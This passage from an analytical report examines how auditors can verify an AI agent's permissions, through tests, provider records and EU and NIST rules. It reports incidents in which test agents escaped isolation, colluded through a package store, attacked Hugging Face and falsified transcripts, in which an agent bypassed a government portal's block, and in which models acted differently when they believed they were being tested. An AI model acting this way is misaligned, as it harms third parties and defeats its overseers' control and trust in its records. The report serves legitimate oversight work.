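An auditor can look for payments from other accounts. If the company's books show that it paid 60 invoices in March and the audited account shows 41 payments, the other 19 came from elsewhere. But this check won't reveal an account that the agent could have used but didn't.

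Network exit rules help close this gap. If the agent's machine can reach only four outside parties, the auditor needs a reliable limit from each of those four, and the agent can't use credentials for any other bank. The auditor needs both kinds of evidence, because exit rules don't limit what the agent does at the bank and the bank's limits don't stop it from going elsewhere. For the invoice agent, the weakest of the four would probably be the second agent, since no provider guarantees how it will respond.

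Actions that each provider allows can also combine into something the company never intended. The invoice agent is allowed to read the invoice folder and pay approved suppliers. It could read one supplier's prices and send them to a competing supplier in the reference text of a one-cent payment. The storage provider would see a permitted read, and the bank would see a small payment to an approved supplier. Only someone with both records, including the reference text, could discover the leak.

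Providers also have a commercial interest in the result. AWS earns money from the gateway it recommends, and writes that organisations need "mathematical certainty" about their policies. Visa earns fees when agents pay by card, and it decides which agents to approve. The company under audit is a paying customer of both. None of this makes their records false, but an auditor should prefer evidence that outsiders can check to a provider's general assurance. One example is a policy that the auditor can analyse independently.

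### A duty to report

Cloud and payment providers hold records that an agent's operator can't rewrite, so lawmakers could require providers to report agents that exceed their declared permissions. Banks in many countries already have to report suspicious transactions. If providers had a similar duty, regulators wouldn't have to depend on the operator to admit a problem, and they might learn of a dangerous change on the day it happened instead of at the next audit.

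The main objection is that a provider usually doesn't know what the operator has declared. A bank can see a payment of 900 euros, but it can't tell that the payment breaks a promise to an auditor. It may not even know that an agent made the payment, if the agent shares a credential with other programs. Providers that faced fines for missed reports would probably report almost every refusal, even though most refusals show that a limit worked. These reports would also reveal a lot about companies' ordinary business. Some operators would respond by moving their agents to their own machines, where no provider could report anything.

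A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. If a regulator asked, a provider would have to list the credentials it had issued for an account, the limits on each one, and every change to those limits during the period. It could answer from its own records without judging whether anyone had done wrong. The cost would be modest, though providers would have to keep the history for at least the interval between audits, and 90 days is too short.

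Automatic reports would make sense in one case, where an operator has registered a particular limit with its provider as part of its declaration. The provider would then notify the auditor whenever someone changed that limit. The invoice company's bank, for example, would send a notice if anyone raised the 500-euro limit, but not each time it refused a payment.

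## Testing the limits directly, and what incidents revealed

If the invoice company's bank says that it refuses payments above 500 euros, the auditor can test this by attempting a payment of 501 euros. If the money arrives, the company's declaration is false, however good its logs and certificates look. If the bank refuses, the auditor knows only that it blocked that payment at that moment, and still has to work out how far the result applies to other payments and other times.

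An auditor can test a payment limit in two ways, which people easily confuse. Asking the agent to pay 501 euros shows whether the model declines. Sending the request straight to the bank, from the agent's machine and with the payment tool's credential, shows whether the bank refuses.

| | The bank refuses | The bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | The payment is outside R, as far as one attempt can show | The payment is in R, and only the model's choice prevents it |
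| The model tries to pay | The payment is outside R, but the model would have made it | The payment is in R and now also in X |

Only the bank's response shows whether the agent can make the payment. The model's response is still useful, because if the system would allow an operation, the model's refusal is the last protection. But a model that declines a request today may accept a reworded version tomorrow.

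### Asking an agent to exceed its scope

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source program that tests whether agents keep to what they declare. It starts from the agent's card, a document in which an agent lists its skills so that other agents can send it work. From the card, AgentTrust writes three kinds of request. For an agent that looks up current weather, they might be:

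- In scope: what is the weather in Paris?
- Out of scope: schedule a meeting for tomorrow.
- Near miss: how much snow did Boston get last winter?

The near-miss request is about weather, but for historical totals, which the card doesn't list. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around such requests, though it gives no counts. For the invoice agent, a near miss might be an approved supplier's bill for 520 euros, or a credit note in the folder next to the invoices.

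A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the auditor has access to the agent's internals, AgentTrust also reads the trace, which records the tools the agent called. If the agent used a declared tool on a request outside its scope, AgentTrust halves the score for that reply. One call to an undeclared tool in any reply reduces the agent's overall score to zero.

The trace matters because an agent can refuse a request in its reply and still act. In one pattern Red Hat describes, the agent replies that it can only help with weather questions, but the trace shows that it called an undeclared tool before writing the refusal. An auditor who saw only the reply would score it highly.

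Some of AgentTrust's design choices suit a developer better than an auditor. It leaves out tool calls that return an error, on the grounds that they reflect the reliability of the service behind the tool. But a bank's refusal may also come back as an error, and an auditor would want to keep it because it shows that the model attempted the refused action. The operator usually supplies the trace, so a deceptive operator could edit it. Red Hat acknowledges that the tests cover only single exchanges, that the scoring model may share the agent's blind spots, and that an agent with dozens of tools may never use some of them during the test.

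The last of these matters most for the invoice agent. AgentTrust would detect the shell only if a request led the agent to use it, and would never detect the unused storage key. A perfect score would mean that the model declined the requests it received.

### Asking the system with a planted credential

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tested what tools can do rather than which requests models will comply with. They studied MCP servers that run on the user's own machine, where approving a tool call usually doesn't limit which files the server can open. They planted a file with a fake credential outside the area a tool needed and checked whether the tool would return it.

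They first had to decide what each tool needed. Their program, MCP-FSD, had a language model propose a boundary from the server's launch settings, the tool's arguments and its description. It then widened the boundary to cover files that the code needs in order to run. Each test had three cases:

1. Without a sandbox, the program asks the tool for the planted file. The reply must contain the fake credential.
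2. Inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, the program makes a legitimate request. It must succeed.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the program repeats the request for the planted file. The credential must not appear.

An auditor could copy this design, because each case rules out a different mistake. A reply without the credential in case 3 means little by itself, since the request may have been malformed. Case 1 shows that the same request works when nothing blocks it, and case 2 shows that the sandbox doesn't block everything.

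| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers catalogued from nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers they classified by purpose and file access | 4,806 |
| Servers with file access whose stated purpose was something else | 787 (16.4% of 4,806) |
| Vulnerable instances confirmed in all three cases | 150 |

Neither figure in the last two rows shows how common violations are. A server counted among the 787 may have a good reason to write files, such as storing notes for an agent, and Huang and colleagues treat the figure only as a coarse signal for choosing what to examine. The 150 can't be turned into a failure rate because it counts tools, not servers, and the researchers picked candidates that looked likely to fail.

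The 150 cases do show that reading the code is not enough. In 38 of them, the code had a check on which files the tool could open, but it didn't work. An auditor could easily have seen the check and assumed it worked. One confirmed flaw was in a Git server published by Anthropic, the company that created MCP. A tool meant to work inside one code repository could take in a file from outside it, and a later call would return the file's contents. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

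The main weakness is that nobody measured how often the inferred boundaries were right, and a boundary that is too tight makes legitimate access look like a breach. The test can also miss real breaches because it mainly checks for the credential in the tool's reply, so a tool that read the file and sent it elsewhere would usually pass. The researchers didn't systematically test whether tools could change or delete files they shouldn't. They also point out that two tools can each respect their own boundary and still break it together, if one writes a file that the other reads.

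### Direct tests of the invoice agent

An auditor could test each of the invoice agent's four discrepancies with decoys and very small payments. A decoy here is a file containing a random string found nowhere else, so the string's source is unmistakable.

| Discrepancy | Test | Result that refutes the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Put a decoy outside the invoice folder and request it with every credential in the agent's environment | The storage provider returns the decoy |
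| Shell | Run a harmless command through the runtime | The command runs |
| Altered payment tool | Ask the tool to pay one cent to an account that the auditor controls and that is not on the approved list | The cent arrives |
| Second agent | Ask the second agent for a decoy, using the invoice agent's connection | The second agent returns it |

These tests have to run on the live machine, without notice, and the auditor should arrange them beforehand with the bank and the storage provider. If a limit does not exist, the test does real damage, so the payment is one cent.

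It also matters which component refuses the request. If the gateway blocks the one-cent payment, the auditor still doesn't know what the payment tool or the bank would have done, and the agent may be able to use the shell to bypass the gateway. The auditor should therefore repeat the request at each later component that the agent could reach without the gateway.

A test covers only what the auditor thinks to try. Nobody would test the storage key without first finding it in the environment. The sandbox runs in the skills study had the same limitation, since they exercised few of each skill's code paths. Direct tests are best for checking a suspicion raised by the configuration, the provider's list of keys or some other record.

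One attempt is usually enough to test the bank's limit, because the bank applies the same rule every time. The second agent might refuse nine requests and grant the tenth, so one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse.

### What 140 clean trials establish

Suppose the auditor asks the second agent for the decoy 140 times, with varied wording, and it refuses every time. Let p be the chance that a request of this kind succeeds. If the trials are independent, the chance of 140 refusals in a row is

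(1 − p)^140.

If p were 5%, this would be less than one in a thousand, so the auditor can reasonably reject a value that high. To find the largest value that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the p at which a clean result would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^140 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 0.021.

The agent could therefore still grant about 2.1% of such requests. After n trials without a breach, the upper bound on p is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of being wrong (here 0.05).

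| Trials without a breach | Upper bound on p at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 2.1% bound applies to a single request, and an agent can make many. If each request had a 2.1% chance of success, 100 independent requests would have an 88% chance of at least one success. R includes even operations that rarely succeed, and no number of clean trials brings the bound down to zero, so this method can't prove that an operation is outside R.

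The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If the auditor wrote 140 polite requests in English, the result doesn't cover requests in another language, or a long conversation in which the invoice agent gradually wears down the second agent's objections. Someone who wants the file will look for wording that works rather than pick requests at random from the auditor's list.

The trials may also not be independent. If an auditor sends the bank the same 501-euro payment 140 times, the same rule produces every refusal, so the auditor has in effect done one trial. The formula would still give 2.1%, but the auditor would have learned nothing about payments to new payees, or about what the bank will do next week if the company changes its settings.

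Zhou uses the same formula to check which model an agent runs. A verifier reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. If 100 independent replays match closely enough, at 99% confidence a substituted model would differ noticeably on at most 4.5% of similar inputs. This works well only for models that produce similar outputs each time they are given the same input. In Zhou's measurements, the similarity between repeated outputs ranged from 0.987 for the most consistent model to 0.169 for the least.

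Replay could show that an operator had replaced the approved model with a cheaper one. It can't show which permissions an agent has, because the invoice agent's model would produce the same outputs whether or not the storage key was in its environment.

### Servers that accept strangers

All these tests start from the credentials and connections the agent has. An agent that can reach the open internet may not need any credentials, because some tool servers accept requests from anyone.

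Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for MCP servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources that included certificate logs, software libraries and internet-wide scans. A program then contacted each address to check that it responded using MCP, which confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with harmless versions of known attacks, checked the strongest findings by hand, and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers.

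Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so they weren't all open to anyone. In the third search, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without a credential. The 91.8% figure is probably too high for internet-facing servers in general, because Padilla couldn't test servers that immediately rejected the program, and those are the most likely to have good access control.

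Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and asked for no credential. The count relies largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and several of the tools may belong to one server. But if even a few work as described, any agent with open internet access can run commands on other people's machines. An operator could therefore accurately list every credential its agent holds and still underestimate R.

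Results like these also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third search, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. If the invoice company depended on such a server, an auditor who tested it on Monday might learn little about the tool the agent used on Thursday. The study is also limited because one person did all the work, nobody has measured how often the automated tests are wrong, and the study could not reach servers on users' own machines.

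### Isolated agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or access to the internet. They could install software packages only from an internal store.

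Neither limit held. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package store, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure to reach the internet. There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, which they used from 11 July to get into Hugging Face's systems.

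An auditor could have found one of these gaps by reading the list of grants. In May, agents had already left messages for each other in the package store, using a credential OpenAI had given them all and without exploiting any flaw. Programs that can write to and read from the same place can communicate, as in Bishop and Snyder's example of the shared mailbox. The isolation was therefore missing from G as well as from R. The route to the internet was harder to foresee because it depended on flaws nobody had known about, so no list of grants would have included it.

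Establishing what had happened took records from two companies. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

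One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the July investigation. Monitoring tools then raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. After the June alert, the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the July alert, OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people in charge of the response didn't realise how much the messages mattered. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An audit that checked only whether monitoring existed would have rated OpenAI well, because it wouldn't have examined how staff responded to the alerts.

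The agents also falsified some of their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR saw this only on a small scale. The agents worked out how to do it themselves, because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would read the transcripts. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the researchers set up the falsification of the 28 logs.

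This incident also shows how trials can be unrepresentative. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that couldn't finish their work tried increasingly risky methods. An auditor who tested the same models only on solvable tasks might have seen hundreds of clean runs. Asking the agents whether the attack was within their scope might not have helped either, because METR describes agents that recognised it was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

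METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

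A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending on the website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that when the site blocked some of the information the agent requested, the agent bypassed the restriction and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

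The initial refusal is the most useful detail for someone testing access. The agent kept trying after the refusal, but an auditor who made the same request once and got the same response might have recorded the files as out of reach. A single refusal is good evidence about one request but weaker evidence about the resource, unless the auditor also knows which rule caused the refusal and what other routes could lead to the same files.

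The Australian government's systems failed to detect the agent's access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI discovered it while reviewing its models' past activity. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got in on 18 June and OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible for the files after another 30 days, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

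Neither OpenAI nor the government had published the technical details by late September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent exploited a flaw or found a path that someone had left open. That is the detail an auditor would most need to test similar sites.

### An open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models reached the internet and then broke into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting one organisation.

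Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment, both believed that the machines had no internet access, and the prompt included this claim. But a configuration error had left the connection open. The models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online, because the supposed limit existed only in the prompt.

Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, one day after it began to look, although the earliest dates from April. The transcripts had recorded everything, but nobody had read them with this question in mind. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

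That review missed another incident, from January, which Anthropic found later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. The incident had therefore gone unnoticed for nearly six months, if not longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from the same partner's evaluations and had the same cause.

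Sampling the agents' runs would have been a poor way to find this error. An auditor who picked 140 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of the six. Opening one outside connection from a test machine would have exposed the error in seconds. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped.

The models also reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. One concluded that a company was real and continued the attack. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided it wasn't. The newest stopped once it decided that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. But if a model's conduct depends on whether it believes it is in a test, its refusals during an audit may not predict what it will do in real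 use, whereas the bank will refuse a 501-euro payment whatever the model believes.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

To estimate how often the limit itself failed, someone would need to know how many of the machines had an open connection. The six runs out of 141,006 are those in which a model broke into a real system, and the connection may have been open in many others where the model never used it. The review also missed at least one case. These figures therefore don't show that such failures are very rare.

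Comparing companies by their number of incidents would be just as misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of these cases because they had kept detailed transcripts and later searched them. A company that deletes its records after a month could have the same gaps and report nothing. Public reports also over-represent dramatic events. If the invoice agent never uses its storage key, there will be no incident to report, even though the company's declaration is false the whole time.

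Still, one incident can refute a claim that a particular limit held, and incidents are a good source of ideas for tests. An auditor could try to open an outside connection from the invoice agent's machine, leave a message where the second agent might find it, and look for another route to any file a server has refused to provide. The auditor could also give the agent an invoice it can't pay within its limits, to see what it tries next.

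## What law and official guidance let an auditor demand

An auditor can test the invoice agent on its live machine, or see the company's configuration files, logs and lists of keys, only if the company agrees or a law forces it to. The European Union's AI Act will let regulators demand some of this evidence, but the relevant duties don't start until December 2027 and cover only certain uses. For most agents, an auditor today depends on contracts, and official guidance is useful mainly as a source of contract clauses.

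### What Article 12 requires an agent to record

The AI Act puts its strictest technical requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An operator that builds an agent for its own work can be both.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, lists three purposes for these records: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and monitoring the system in operation.

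Article 12 lists specific records for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

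The reference to substantial modifications might help an auditor a little. The Act defines these as changes after release that weren't foreseen in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a high-risk agent's payment tool began to accept new payees, that might qualify, and the log should help identify the change. A storage key that had been in the agent's environment from the start would not qualify, because nothing changed.

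### Retention and authorities' access

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for as long as its purpose warrants, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The requirement covers only logs under their control, so it may not include a tool supplier's logs.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. It must describe, where relevant, how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems. This makes the documentation closer than the logs to a statement of the system's access, but the provider writes it, so an auditor should treat it as a declaration that needs checking.

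Article 21 lets national authorities obtain the logs and the documentation if they give reasons. Article 74 adds access to the data used to train and test the system. The source code is the most useful evidence about an agent with an altered tool, but authorities can see it only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. EU product law also lets them inspect premises without notice, which would help them search for stray keys. A company that gives authorities misleading information risks a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

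All these rights belong to public authorities. An auditor who works for a customer gets none of them from the Act.

### Which agents are covered, and from when

The high-risk class has two parts. Annex III lists uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Unless an Annex III system profiles people, its provider can still conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task.

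Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how much it can access. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if it can open only one folder. The invoice agent probably isn't, although it holds a key to all the company's storage, because paying suppliers is not an Annex III use. Many agents that write code, answer email or book travel would fall outside the class for the same reason.

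The duties were due to start for Annex III uses in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain Article 12 and the retention duties.

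Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, points out that high-risk systems already on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though any that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could cause disputes over agents, because an agent can gain a tool without anyone releasing a new version. The exemption may end within weeks if a new tool counts as a significant design change, but otherwise an old agent could keep gaining access for years without the logging duty applying.

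### What an auditor can get today

| Evidence | Who holds it | How to get it today | What the AI Act adds for high-risk agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and code | Operator and tool suppliers | A contract with each of them | Authorities can demand documentation, and code as a last resort |
| Logs of tool calls | Operator | A contract | Authorities can demand logs under the company's control |
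| Lists of keys and grants | Authorization server, storage provider, bank | The operator's permission to ask each issuer | No named duty to keep them |
| History of spending and access limits | Cloud provider, bank | The operator's permission, if the provider still has the history | No named duty to keep it |

The last two rows contain the best evidence for a claim that an agent has its declared permissions and "nothing else". Financial auditors already ask banks to confirm a client's balances directly, so that the client can't edit the answer. An auditor could likewise ask a bank or storage provider to list every credential on the company's account. The company would have to consent, but a customer could learn something from a refusal.

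European data protection authorities already have wider powers where personal data is involved. If the invoice agent can open the payroll files, an authority can order the company to provide the information the authority needs and can inspect the company's equipment. It could ask which programs can open those files, which is a question about R, but it would have much less reason to ask about the 500-euro limit.

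### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could supply the list of records that Article 12 lacks. The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems. Both were still drafts in 2025.

The European text would carry more legal weight. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A draft (marked "pr" in its name) gives no such presumption, and an international standard gives it only if European standards bodies adopt it and the EU cites it.

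Even a finished logging standard would help with permission claims only if it treated changes to tools and credentials as events to record.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

The May 2026 guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies is more useful than Article 12 for checking access, but nobody has to follow it. It recommends that operators:

- give each agent the least access its task requires, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions
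- keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it
- log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them for drift
- keep agents from writing to the logs, and use several independent monitoring systems that check one another

One of its scenarios closely resembles that of the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

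Refusing unregistered keys might not disable the invoice agent's storage key, since the company may well have registered that key to the administrator. The storage service would also have to check who was presenting the key. The agencies recommend such a check, with a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes paying suppliers.

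Australia has separate guidance for government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for monitoring that tracks changes in an agent's authorisations, and warns that an agent may keep its access if nobody shuts it down properly. An auditor could ask any operator for records of authorisation changes and agent shutdowns.

### NIST's identity project

The US standards agency NIST is working on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper asking for comments on authorisation, auditing and non-repudiation (making it hard for someone to deny an action later) (NIST, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, about 650 responses came by email.

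The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warns that when agents use people's logins, audit logs don't show whether the agent or the person acted. Its members have seen private equity firms set up assistants for email and shared files this way. NIST observes that companies often keep broad, role-based rights when they move to modern authorization systems, so replacing old keys doesn't necessarily fix excessive access.

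In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for the project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary, revocable access. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should leave a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. This doesn't protect the record from the operator.

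NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. Biometric Update expects demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples, but NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes a demonstration as only one possible outcome. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to write instead of "AI".) An auditor can cite the ten principles in a contract, but can't yet require a company to match a finished NIST design.

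NIST, with CISA and the National Security Agency, also published ten voluntary practices in October for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include least privilege, sending outbound network traffic through a monitored gateway, and independent external auditors. The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's controls. They treat an attacker's instructions as instructions, so an auditor who asked only for control incidents would miss a case where hidden text in an invoice tricked the agent into paying a stranger.

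TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices because they call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not grants and access tokens. An executive at Mitiga, a security company that may gain from wider monitoring, wrote the article. The criticism is still sound, because only evidence about credentials would reveal the unused storage key.

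### State laws on frontier developers

Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, deal with a developer's safety framework, which is its published plan for managing severe risks from its models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that California already imposes binding duties and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An Illinois auditor might examine the company that made the invoice agent's model, but wouldn't look for a storage key that the invoice company left in the agent's environment.

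### What assurance standards add

Accountants can check claims like the invoice company's under ISAE 3000, the international standard for engagements that check statements other than past financial accounts. The standard gives them no legal powers. Zhao explains that before accepting the work, practitioners who follow it ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence.

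The criteria would have to specify whether an unused key counts as access and how many exceptions are acceptable. An auditor of annual accounts might ignore a single payment of 501 euros as too small to matter, but a claim of "nothing else" allows no such exception unless the parties agree on one.

Sampling can save a lot of work, provided the sample comes from the right list. Auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Suppose the bank lists 41 payments and the gateway's log contains 40 of them. Every entry in the log will match a payment at the bank, so checking entries from the log can't reveal the missing one. If the auditor instead picks 20 payments at random from the bank's list and looks for them in the log, there is a 49% chance (20 in 41) that the sample includes the missing one. Checking all 41 would certainly find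 it, and is easy with so few payments.

The auditor also has to be independent. A firm that set up the agent's permissions shouldn't audit them. Even an outside firm is paid by the operator, so a customer with enough bargaining power might prefer to choose its own auditor.

If the company withholds important evidence, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. This gives the auditor leverage when a customer's contract requires a clean report. The customer should also check what period the report covers. In SOC 2, an American scheme that many cloud companies use, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. A claim about all of March needs a Type 2 report whose scope explicitly includes the agent's tools and credentials.

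### How many organisations could supply the evidence

The available figures are partial. Otsuka and colleagues put the share of organisations with agents on shared API keys at 45.6%, which suggests that nearly half would struggle to show which agent made a given request. The rest may also be unable to support a claim of "nothing else", since an organisation can give every agent its own key and still leave an old key in an agent's environment.

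The finding that 53% of open-source MCP servers relied on static keys supports the same conclusion, and it comes from examining software instead of asking people. But a static key isn't necessarily shared, and the analysis sampled public code, not companies. Surveys in this area probably overstate readiness, because a company that has never searched for stray keys can't report them. The responses to NIST aren't conclusive either, since they came from organisations that chose to respond.

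### Cost, confidentiality and paper compliance

Checking a permission claim requires a history of the agent's tools, credentials and limits, but not its reasoning. Operators can fairly object that good records are expensive, and ASD's ACSC acknowledges that agents produce very large logs, much of them repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. But tools, credentials and limits usually change far less often than the agent acts. The first thorough search for keys and shells is likely to cost more than storing their history, and a small company may find it cheaper to give the agent a clean machine with only the credentials it needs.

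Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a full list of an agent's keys and connections would also help an attacker. The auditor can reduce the risk by inspecting the list on the company's premises and recording what each key gives access to without copying the key.

Companies may still produce the required paperwork without limiting what their agents can do. For example, a detailed log of permitted payments could satisfy Article 12 even if the agent still had the storage key. More logging of the same kind wouldn't help. A regulator would learn more from an unannounced search of the machine and a dated list of the agent's credentials that the bank and the storage provider had each confirmed.
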